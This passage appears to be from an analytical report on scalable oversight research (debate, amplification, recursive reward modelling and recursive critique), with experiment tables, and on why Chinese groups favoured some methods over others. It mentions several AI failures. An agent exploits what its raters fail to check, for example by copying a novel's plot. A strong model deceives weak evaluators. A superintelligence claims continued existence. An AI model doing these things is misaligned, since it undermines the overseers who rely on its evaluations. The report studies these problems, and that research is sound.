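Despite the number of papers, the Western programme is small. The authors' affiliations, acknowledgements and code lead to at least six organisations:

- OpenAI, where the method originated in 2018
- Google DeepMind, for the complexity theory of 2023 and Kenton and colleagues' experiments
- the UK AI Security Institute, for the safety case
- New York University, whose earlier debate code Elasky and colleagues' project appears to have extended
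- Palaestra Research
- the Australian AI Safety Institute, which collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026)

Six is a minimum, because the list doesn't include the institutions behind Khan and colleagues' study or several of the 2026 papers. The theory is even more concentrated. Geoffrey Irving is an author of the 2018 proposal, doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate, the safety case, *Debate is efficient with your time* and a 2025 forum post on the theory. Most universities in the United States and Europe have therefore contributed no more to debate theory than most Chinese ones, and the West could have had very little of it if a few people had left.

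## Amplification and critiques of critiques

In a debate, the judge only has to settle the points the two sides disagree on. Iterated amplification, which OpenAI researchers also proposed in 2018, requires an answer to every part of the question.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a loop:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into smaller ones.
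2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Engineers train the model to give the combined answer directly, without splitting anything.
5. The improved model takes over as the assistant, and the loop repeats.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls steps 1 to 3 the amplification operator. At first the assistants' answers are useless, so the person can only answer questions that need no help. The model learns to answer those, which lets the person answer slightly harder ones. To save the person's time, another model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and then generates the training data.

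Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five artificial tasks. In one, a rule sends each of 64 positions to another, and the model has to work out where a given number of steps leads. Suppose the rule sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 5 and 5 to 3. To find out where four steps from 1 lead, it's enough to ask where two steps lead (to 2) and where two more lead from there (to 3). Paths of two or three steps need no assistant, because the rule can be looked up directly. Once the model knows these, it can help with paths of four to seven steps, and after three more doublings it reaches paths of 32 to 63 steps, without being given the correct answers to the longer problems.

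The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

However, a hand-written program took the person's place, and the researchers had chosen tasks that they knew how to split. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split interesting real tasks. They argue that people probably can, and give the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. Assistants could separately estimate the costs, the likely number of passengers and the risks, and a person would then weigh these. The split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten assistants and a coordinator do even 10% better than one assistant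 alone, the model can learn something from their answer. But if no way of splitting a task improves on the model's own answer, training on the combined answer won't improve the model.

Errors are the other weak point. Suppose the model answers the simplest questions correctly with probability p, and each harder question requires m correct answers from the level below. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the accuracy d levels up is

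$$p^{(m^d)}$$

With p = 99%, m = 2 and d = 4, this is only 85%. In the experiments, accuracy fell slightly from one level to the next. The program also had a safeguard that a person might not have. When finding the shortest route through a network, for example, it could check whether the suggested first stop was next to the starting point, and it returned a question mark if the answers didn't fit together. This doesn't catch a wrong answer that is consistent with the others.

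### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling uses AI assistants to evaluate work instead of producing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed the method at DeepMind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). An agent first learns a simple task from ordinary human feedback. It then helps the user rate a second agent's work on a harder task, and so on.

One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take users far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing the novel, and users can train assistants for them in the same way.

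Leike and colleagues classify their method as a form of iterated amplification, but it trains the agent on ratings instead of by imitation. A model trained by imitation learns to give the answer that the person and the assistants produced together, whereas an agent trained on ratings can find a solution that none of them could have produced, as long as they recognise it as good. The agent can also exploit whatever they fail to check. For example, an agent writing a novel may learn to copy an existing plot if no assistant compares its plot with those of other novels. The list of things to check therefore has to be complete, and Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent draw it up and another look for omissions.

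Leike and colleagues point out that evaluation isn't always easier than production. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it, but they expect checking to be easier than finding if the agent must also explain its answer.

They leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. If the errors stay within bounds, an argument like mathematical induction could show that every agent in the chain is aligned. Engels and his co-authors at MIT studied a similar chain in theory, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They worked out when such a chain succeeds and how many levels it should have. More levels narrow the gap between each model and the next, but they also add steps that can fail. If each of five steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only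 59% of the time.

Good answers or high ratings don't show what a model is trying to do. For this reason, one proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals* combines amplification with occasional oversight, in which a person and the current model together examine the model during training. Ji and colleagues describe a similar challenge for recursive reward modelling, where people need tools to detect deceptive behaviour in both the agent and its reward model.

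### Experiments since 2018

Some later experiments tested parts of these loops with language models. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 project by Wu and others as work on task decomposition. In that project, a model summarised sections of a book and then summarised the summaries, with human feedback. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) presents results by Saunders and colleagues on assisted evaluation, the main ingredient of recursive reward modelling. But recursive reward modelling also requires training the next model on the assisted ratings, which McAleese and colleagues did not test in 2024. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls it premature to rank recursive reward modelling against debate or step-by-step reward models for agents in commercial use.

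It is unclear whether any Chinese group has trained a model by amplification or recursive reward modelling. Finding out would take a search in Chinese and English that excludes surveys such as Ji and colleagues', which only describe the methods.

Such a search would also have to exclude most papers on AI agents that split up tasks. An agent might plan a trip by having one model look for trains and another look for hotels. This is ordinary division of labour unless the combined result trains the next model. The experiment would also have to pass the capability-gap test to count as a test of oversight.

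Two Chinese projects use methods close to amplification. In one, by Sang and colleagues, the strong model gave its weak supervisor background information. This resembles a single round of amplification with a small model in place of the person, but the supervisor didn't split the questions into smaller ones, and the researchers didn't use the trained student as the next assistant.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is closer to recursive reward modelling, because its meta-verifier helped grade the proofs used in later training. But it is company research, and it does not involve a weaker overseer.

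### What the evaluator sees in recursive critique

Wen, Lou and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu, tested a different kind of recursion. (The first author is not the Wen who led the RLHF study at Tsinghua.) They start from the premise that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Since a critique also has to be produced, they reason that criticising a critique should be easier than writing it, and that the same should hold at every further level.

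| Level | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|
| Answer | The question |
| Level 1, critique | The question and two answers |
| Level 2, critique of critiques | All of that and two level 1 critiques |
| Level 3 | All of that and two level 2 critiques |

At every level, the evaluator explains their reasoning and then answers the original question. They can reject both opinions they are given, unlike a debate judge, who has to pick a winner. Unlike in amplification, the evaluator doesn't need a solution to every part of the problem, because each critique can concentrate on the steps that seem to matter most.

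A higher level might do better only because more people have worked on the question. To control for this, the researchers compared each level with a majority vote that took about the same effort. A level 3 judgment requires seven pieces of work, including the judgment itself. The same effort could instead produce seven independent answers, or two answers and five critiques of them.

The researchers also compared each level with a majority vote among the opinions from all the levels below. This is a weak control for level 1, because there are only two opinions. If the two differed, the researchers picked one at random, so on average the vote is exactly as accurate as a single answer.

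### People judging other people

The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full-time labelling data. They answered 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five sources. These were the reading section of CET-6 (an English test for university students), the mathematics and Chinese parts of the university entrance examination, and two sets of questions from the civil service examination, one on logic and language and the other made up of puzzles with figures. The researchers assigned people to levels at random, and everyone took part at every level.

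The table shows accuracy in percent. The votes in the last two columns took as much effort as a level 2 judgment.

| Test | Answer | Level 1 | Level 2 | Vote of answers | Vote of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Civil service | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |
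| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |

Accuracy rose with each level on all five tests, but much of the gain disappears when the methods compared use equal effort. Level 2 beat the vote among critiques by 4 points in mathematics, tied with it in Chinese and led by 0.2 to 2.6 points on the other three tests. With 64 questions, a 4-point lead is fewer than three questions. These results are decent evidence that critiques help, but they only weakly support the idea that critiques of critiques add much to a few ordinary critiques.

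The researchers tried level 3 on two of the tests. Accuracy rose to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best voting results with equal effort. Both leads again amount to fewer than three questions.

People also became faster and more confident on most tests. In English, the average time per question fell from 18.4 minutes when answering to 14.2 minutes at level 3, and confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. In mathematics, confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.0, but time hardly changed. These times cover only the last person's work. An English question at level 3 took the whole group almost two hours, so the method would save human time only if a model wrote the lower levels.

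Practice may explain some of the improvement. A critique has to be written after the answer it assesses, so the higher levels came later for any given question, and the researchers held feedback sessions as the work went on.

### People judging a stronger model

In the next experiment, two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and the same participants judged the last critiques. The questions were harder mathematics problems and the reading section of TEM-4, a test for students of English. Accuracy is again in percent.

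| Test and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person, level 1 | Person, level 2 | Person, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

This experiment passes the capability-gap test, although the gap between people and the model was tiny in the top row; it was more than 30 points in the bottom row. People who had read two of the model's answers did better than the model alone in all four cases, and far better than people without help.

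The evidence for further levels is much weaker. Accuracy fell from level 2 to level 3 in three of the four rows. Wen and colleagues write that people were consistently more accurate than the model's output one level down, but people were less accurate in two of the 12 comparisons. In English with the larger model, for example, people at level 2 scored 64.1%, while the model's critiques scored 65.6%.

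Confidence rose more reliably than accuracy. In mathematics with the larger model, confidence rose from 2.2 without help to 3.6 at level 2. Average time fell in most cases, though the reductions in mathematics were small and uneven.

The researchers don't report equal-effort votes for this experiment, so it's unclear how much the human judges added. A vote among several of the model's answers might have produced a similar gain without taking up anyone's time.

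They also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. This makes sense for comparing levels, since the model's answers to those questions would all have agreed. But a model most needs supervision on the questions it always gets wrong, where the evaluator would see two wrong answers and probably favorable critiques of them.

### Models judging their own work

When Wen and colleagues replaced the people with models, most of the benefit disappeared. Each model answered questions on mathematics, science, general knowledge and reading, then critiqued its own work up to level 3. In most cases, critiques at any level brought little or no improvement in accuracy over the original answers. Concordia AI noted this limitation in its newsletter summary of the paper.

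The researchers then examined harder questions, which Google's Gemma 2 9B or Qwen2.5 14B had answered correctly in some attempts but fewer than 70%. For both models, level 1 critiques beat the original answers to these questions on all five datasets. Some of this gain may only reflect a second try, since the researchers had picked questions the models often got wrong. Continuing to level 3 helped in five of the ten cases and hurt in the other five. Four of the five improvements came from Qwen, so the ability seems to differ between models.

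The next table shows why extra levels added so little. It gives the percentage of correct judgments, depending on whether the two opinions the model judged were right.

| Model and level | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, level 1 | 64.3 | 42.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, level 3 | 92.8 | 51.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, level 1 | 98.4 | 55.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, level 3 | 98.9 | 52.3 | 1.3 |

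Qwen almost always accepted an answer that both opinions supported, whether or not it was right. When only one opinion was right, Qwen chose it little more than half the time. Gemma sometimes corrected a shared mistake at level 1 but rarely did so at level 3.

Wen and colleagues suggest training models to find critical errors and making their critiques more varied, for example by using several models. They also report that recursive critique works when a weaker model supervises a stronger one, although the best approach depends on how the two models compare.

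### Whether each level is easier

Rising accuracy doesn't show that each level is easier than the one below. Suppose an evaluator always accepts an answer that both opinions share and, when only one opinion is right, picks it with probability b. If a share p of the opinions is correct and their errors are independent, the evaluator's accuracy is

$$p' = p + (2b - 1)\,p\,(1 - p)$$

With p = 60% and b = 80%, accuracy rises to 74%. If another evaluator compares two such judgments with the same b, accuracy rises to 86%. The gain comes from having another chance to settle disagreements at each level, not from better evaluators or an easier task. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the gain would be smaller because the critiques concern the same two answers, and their errors aren't independent.

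If b is 50%, adding levels improves nothing. Qwen's 55.5% allows a gain of at most 2.8 points per level, which roughly fits its results on four of the five datasets. Wen and colleagues' own explanation is partly similar. They suggest that people are better at comparing two things than judging one alone, and that earlier critiques give them a structure to work with.

The claim that each level is easier also depends on what a critique contains. Wen and colleagues give the example of a long proof, where a critique picks out the important steps. This helps if the critique reports an error, because the evaluator knows where to look. If it reports none, the evaluator has to trust it or read the whole proof.

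Suppose a proof has 200 steps and the mistake is in step 140. Both critics overlook it and object to step 30, which is fine. An evaluator at level 2 correctly rejects the objection, and another at level 3 correctly agrees with the rejection, but the flawed proof passes. The participants in these experiments could still reread a short question and solve it themselves, which someone supervising a superhuman system could not do.

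In a debate, an opponent who noticed the mistake at step 140 of the proof would win by pointing it out. In recursive self-critique, the model that wrote the proof also writes the critiques, so it may well miss the mistake again. Researchers could measure this risk by planting errors that none of the lower-level critiques mention and counting how many the final evaluator finds.

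## Why some methods were taken up and others were not

Chinese groups took up weak-to-strong training, critics and verifiers. Few tried debate as an oversight method, and no clear case of amplification has been found. Possible reasons include cost, usefulness for other research, ease of scoring, funding and how researchers define the problem.

Ignorance of the methods is the easiest explanation to rule out, because Ji and colleagues' survey had already explained both debate and amplification to readers in China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) offers weaker evidence. It examines 61 mainland media sources that covered four Western essays about superintelligent AI, two of which probably reached more than a million readers. About 85% of the sources took no position on the essay they described. The essays are about risk and geopolitics, so the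 coverage doesn't show that anyone knew about debate or amplification.

### Cost

If cost decided which methods research groups chose, most would pick experiments that run on small open models, and only well-funded groups would try more expensive ones. Weak-to-strong training fits this prediction. Sang and colleagues responded to OpenAI's paper within about two months, using one dataset and models as small as GPT-2.

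Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* that many groups pay to have GPT-4 write critiques. They give the high price as one reason to train a specialised critic instead, along with unstable service, results that others can't reproduce and the risk of leaking data. These reasons don't explain why a group would choose critics over debate.

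A debate with a small model as judge also takes little compute, and Sang and colleagues ran one as part of the same study. Researchers in Shenzhen trained the 72-billion-parameter critic SCRIT, even though that must have taken far more compute.

Human participants cost more, but Chinese groups have used them too, in the Tsinghua-led RLHF study and the recursive critique experiments. At least some Chinese groups should therefore be able to afford a modest debate study with human judges. Cost may limit the number of such studies, but it doesn't explain why so few groups have tried debates with a model as judge.

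### Use in capability work

Capability work makes models better at their tasks, whether or not anyone can supervise them. If groups mainly wanted to improve capabilities, they would build critics and verifiers, because these can improve a model's reasoning. They would also prefer multi-agent debate to oversight debate.

Both predictions hold. DeepCritic's critiques raised a larger model's mathematics scores, and Chinese work on debate began with multi-agent debate. Huang and colleagues state the aim openly, asking how to keep improving a model that is already more intelligent than people, as well as keep it safe. They describe the essence of their proposal as "self-refinement or self-improvement".

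*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports conversations with employees of Chinese AI companies, who said that project leads want senior researchers to work on capabilities and that many people consider slowing development too costly. CMLKevin and Sun run an AI safety community in China and are seeking donors to fund audits of the companies' training tasks, so they have an interest in describing a shortage of safety work. Their account concerns companies and may not apply to universities.

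Weak-to-strong training is the main exception, since the capability motive explains interest in it less well than interest in critics. A group that only wanted a better model would normally train it on correct answers or on a stronger model's labels. Weak labels are useful mainly for simulating a future in which no better labels exist. The Renmin group's bounds on how much a student model can gain, and Yang and colleagues' study of hidden errors, also have little immediate use in a product.

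### Scoring the results

Researchers may choose methods they can score automatically. If so, most experiments would use questions with known answers, and methods for open-ended work would be rare. Chinese research on critics fits this explanation well, since it concentrates on mathematics and code. Huang and colleagues write that their framework would be very difficult to run smoothly in general but is feasible for those two subjects.

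Researchers can score an oversight debate by comparing the judge's verdicts with an answer key, as Sang and colleagues did. Scoring is a greater obstacle for amplification, because answer keys exist for artificial tasks but not for the complex real decisions the method is meant to help with.

The long time it takes to develop debate theory could also put researchers off, although the Renmin group has published a good deal of theory about weak-to-strong training. China also has experts in computational complexity, such as Andrew Yao, who won a Turing Award for his work on the theory of computation. One difference is that the Renmin researchers could test their theorems on small models in the same paper. The main theorems about debate assume much more capable players, so a small experiment provides little evidence about them.

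The table compares the methods on these three points. The ratings are rough.

| Method | Works with small open models | Useful in capability work | Answer key available | Known Chinese experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | Yes | Little | Yes | Several universities |
| Critics and verifiers | Yes | Yes | In mathematics and code | Several universities and companies |
| Multi-agent debate | Yes | Yes | Often | Several universities |
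| Oversight debate with a model as judge | Yes | Little | Yes | At least one university and one company |
| Amplification | On artificial tasks | Possibly | On artificial tasks | No clear case |

Weak-to-strong training and oversight debate have the same ratings for cost, capability work and scoring, but many more Chinese groups tried weak-to-strong training. These three factors together therefore can't explain the difference.

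Chinese researchers may have taken up weak-to-strong generalization more readily than debate because OpenAI had given them an experiment to build on. In December 2023, the company published a complete weak-to-strong experiment with code, a simple score and several obvious open problems. A university group could change one part, such as the loss or the choice of labels, and compare its result with OpenAI's. Early results for debate were less encouraging, because the first Western experiments with human judges had found no benefit.

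This explanation is an inference from the timing, but researchers could test it. If it is right, Chinese universities would publish variations on an equally simple debate experiment, with a fixed weak judge and a clear score, within months of a well-known laboratory releasing one.

### Universities and funding

In July 2026, Labenz spent two weeks in China talking to researchers and company leaders. He found no equivalent of the American nonprofit sector, where a few people can persuade one rich patron to fund an unpopular idea for a decade. The university researchers who do similar work in China follow ordinary academic careers. His account relies partly on conversations with people he doesn't name, so others can't check those parts. If this difference affects which research gets done, China should have little research that takes many years and may never produce a usable result.

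In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino blames a lack of funding more than attitudes. He met talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time but had almost nowhere to do so. He attributes independent organisations' lack of money partly to two laws from 2016.

The Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. It encourages donors to support causes that the government already recognises, such as health and education. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. Before that law, many Chinese nonprofits received 80–90% of their funding from abroad. In the years after it, they came to receive 80–90% from within China, according to research by Shawn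 Shieh that Corvino cites.

Corvino also reports that Chinese charities of all kinds received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion for American ones. Companies provided 77% of the Chinese donations, whereas individuals provided 67% of the American ones, so an individual donor is a less likely source of money in China. But as EconoTimes points out, such totals don't show how much reaches independent safety researchers. Corvino estimates that Western philanthropists spend between $250 million and $600 million a year on AI safety, but he has no matching figure for China.

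Two older sources describe worse conditions. Sixth Tone reported Concordia AI's view that the Chinese government had not yet made a major investment in safety research. A forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, mentions only one group doing technical alignment work in China, whose founder personally paid for everything. The number of research groups has since grown, so that description is out of date.

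Some university researchers who write about superalignment receive public money. Huang and colleagues acknowledge two grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, and a Beijing city science project funded a paper by Zeng Yi and others that proposes a different approach. This funding is not evidence that anyone has set up a large programme for oversight research. For example, one of Huang's grants comes from a scheme for distinguished young scholars.

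The shortage of charitable money is a weaker explanation for the lack of debate research than it first appears. In the West, debate developed largely at two AI companies and a government institute, not at the kind of small independent nonprofit that Corvino and Labenz find missing in China. These three organisations had paid staff who could work on a method for years before it was useful.

China has few comparable positions. ChinaTalk describes Shanghai AI Lab as the state-backed institution that comes closest to focusing on safety, though safety is only part of its work. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of people who already had jobs elsewhere, and it started without its own budget and staff.

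Commercial customers are unlikely to fund the missing research. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors that help companies get onto the government's list of approved AI products, which already has more than 6,000 entries. A company that hires a vendor for this purpose has no reason to pay for experiments on debate.

Academic careers may also favour methods that produce results quickly. A doctoral student who adds a new loss to OpenAI's experiment can have results within months, while one who works on debate theory may have nothing to publish for a long time. This is a plausible inference from how academic careers generally work, and it applies to American students too. Career incentives may also encourage authors to mention superalignment in papers that are really about reasoning. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* warns against taking a statement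 in a paper from Peking University as proof that Chinese intellectuals take the subject seriously.

The experiments on recursive critique count against the institutional explanation because they show that Chinese institutions can support work with no immediate commercial use, at least for a single paper.

### Huang Minlie's roadmap

Groups might also choose different methods because they define the problem differently. Huang Minlie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, and his co-authors define superalignment as the problem of learning from unreliable labels when a task is too complex for experts to label correctly and the model is more capable than the experts. Under this definition, researchers need to find training methods that work despite the unreliable labels and need little human labour.

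With this definition, weak-to-strong generalization is an obvious research topic, and Huang and colleagues list it first, followed by scalable oversight and evaluation. Their own framework relies on critique and has three parts:

1. An attacker writes questions that the model in training is likely to get wrong.
2. The model in training, which they call the learner, answers them.
3. A critic explains what is good or bad about each answer, and the learner trains on this feedback.

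The loop then repeats. For example, if the learner often overlooks conditions in counting problems, the attacker writes more problems with conditions that are easy to overlook. The critic points out each omission, and the learner trains on the feedback. People intervene in only a small share of cases.

Huang and colleagues cite early versions of each part. In the AutoDetect system, for example, one model listed task types, another wrote questions, and a third analysed low-scoring answers. The system found weaknesses in models such as ChatGPT and Claude with a success rate of more than 30%.

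The roadmap by Huang and colleagues sorts existing oversight proposals into splitting up tasks, feedback from a powerful model, and debate judged by a person. But their own framework has no second debater to defend an opposing answer. They prefer written critiques to numerical rewards, because critiques contain more information and don't require a separate reward model.

The framework doesn't need a capability gap either. The attacker, learner and critic can be different versions of the same model, so a mistake they all share could go uncorrected in every round. Huang and colleagues recognise that models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose variety or forget rare cases, and that it remains unclear when a human expert should intervene.

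### Zeng Yi's co-alignment

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, reject the idea that people alone should set the goal. Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Zeng and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight have "fundamental flaws" as methods for aligning a superintelligence. A strong model may deceive a weak evaluator, and a superintelligent one may have no reason to keep acting as a student.

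They object to amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate because all three depend on human feedback and fixed guidelines. They argue that a system that only follows such signals doesn't understand why it should avoid harm, and they propose a two-part alternative.

The external half leaves final decisions to people. Automated tools would test the system, find cases where its values differ from people's, explain why, and correct the problem. This is closest to critique and judge models, although Zeng and colleagues also want to examine how the system represents values internally.

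The internal half would give AI a sense of self and then empathy. A system would first learn about its own body, experiences and effects on others, and could then learn to infer what others think and feel. For example, a robot that knows what it is like to run out of power might interrupt its work to help another robot with a low battery. Zeng and colleagues want to start while AI is still controllable, and compare this to teaching a child. They cite two early studies in which agents put others' interests before their own.

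"Co-alignment" means human values would change as well. Zeng and colleagues expect a superintelligence to ask for rights such as privacy and continued existence, and they want people and AI to develop shared values.

The external half of Zeng and colleagues' proposal still faces the original problem of oversight, because the automated tools would have to evaluate a system more capable than the people using them. Empathy doesn't remove this problem, since, as they acknowledge, a system that understands other minds can also use that ability to deceive them. And if human values are supposed to change along with the AI, it becomes harder to tell whether people have revised their values for good reasons or been manipulated by the system. The paper reports no experiment that could answer these objections.

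Zeng's position seems unusual in China. Labenz found that the safety researchers he met preferred clear rules and reliable obedience over giving an AI a good character. He asked repeatedly whether anyone was basing alignment on Chinese philosophy, and nobody gave him an example, although Zeng and colleagues had cited the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming on good and evil more than a year earlier.

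### Whether definitions decide the method

If researchers chose methods based on their definitions, those who share Huang's view would work on critics and weak-to-strong training, and those who share Zeng's would not work on oversight methods. Huang's co-author Pei Ke fits this pattern, but Ke had already led the work on CritiqueLLM in 2023, a year before the roadmap appeared. The roadmap may therefore describe what the group was already doing.

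People who doubt that oversight will control a superintelligence can still find it useful for current systems. Yang Yaodong, one of Zeng's co-authors, also worked on Aligner, in which a weak model corrects a strong one. Researchers at Zeng's institutions have used multi-agent debate to evaluate the safety of language models.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an international agenda from July 2026, is further evidence that Chinese scientists count debate as part of the field. It sets out the results of a meeting in May, and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was its third lead writer. The steering committee included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Lab. Other contributors came from Fudan and Zhejiang universities and from companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

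The research frontiers that the agenda lists for scalable oversight include better debate protocols, oversight that still works when people make systematic errors, and using people and trusted weaker models to monitor a stronger model that may not be trustworthy. The passage doesn't mention weak-to-strong training or critique models by name. A core gap it identifies is that nobody has verified whether the overseeing AI systems are themselves aligned. This matters more as companies use AI to supervise their own AI research.

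Casper and Mindermann also warn that scalable oversight is "not uniquely useful for safety". A company could use the same methods to build models too capable for people to monitor reliably. This concern applies directly to critic models that improve another model's reasoning.

The document is only moderate evidence of what Chinese researchers think. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it in a personal capacity, and any one of them may not have asked for more research on debate. However, senior Chinese scientists were willing to be listed as contributors to an agenda that includes such research.

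### Whether the pattern is Chinese

Most of these explanations would apply equally to American universities, where academics also have limited computing power, need publishable results and find answer keys convenient. If Western universities also seldom study debate as an oversight method, the contrast is between a few funded programmes and everyone else rather than between Chinese and Western research.

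American university research on the other methods supports this view. Work on weak-to-strong training at Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford, and on weak critics at Rutgers, has close Chinese counterparts. New York University is an exception because researchers there have worked on debate. Western debate theory depends on very few people and organisations.

A handful of examples can't show whether the explanation is specific to China. A better test would take AI departments of similar size in China and the West and compare the share that have published an experiment with a debate judge weaker than the debaters. If the share is small in both places, there is little need for a specifically Chinese explanation. If it is much larger in the West, differences in funding and careers become more important as explanations.

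Interviews would also help. The existing testimony covers the price of GPT-4's critiques, the shortage of independent jobs and the priorities of company managers, but none of it comes from a group that considered debate or amplification and chose something else. Sang and colleagues would be good people to interview because they have tried debate.

### New teams in 2026

The best evidence that conditions are changing comes from ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in October 2026 (*字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*) that Seed, the company's AI research division, was setting up a separate department for model safety and alignment. The department's head, Yan Lin, will report directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. According to the Chinese reports the newspaper summarised, Seed is the first frontier AI laboratory in China to create such a department. Other laboratories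 have mostly left safety to their companies' general compliance staff.

The department will write rules for how models should behave, build safety evaluations, carry out alignment training, develop safeguards and monitor risks. It will focus particularly on AI agents and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Scalable oversight isn't mentioned in the published plans, although evaluating and monitoring agents could both require it.

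It's unclear how many new positions this creates. The existing Responsible AI team and part of the chat model team will move into the department. A month later, CMLKevin and Sun estimated that the main Chinese AI companies each had only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. They didn't explain how they arrived at this figure.

If a lack of long-term jobs held back Chinese debate research, a department like this could eventually provide them, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in the West. But according to Lianhe Zaobao, people at Seed see safety as a core capability that determines whether they can deploy models on a large scale. That gives them a stronger reason to build monitors and critics for current agents than to study debates about questions no one can yet answer. Any direct benefit to universities would have to come from the department's planned outside partnerships.

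A new AI safety hub at Tsinghua University's College of AI could matter more for academic work. Labenz attended its launch in July 2026, where speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models, and said they wanted to send students abroad and host researchers from other countries. Presenters credited earlier work by Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Of these, only the UK institute has played a large part in debate research, so closer contact with Western groups won't necessarily lead the hub's students to study debate.
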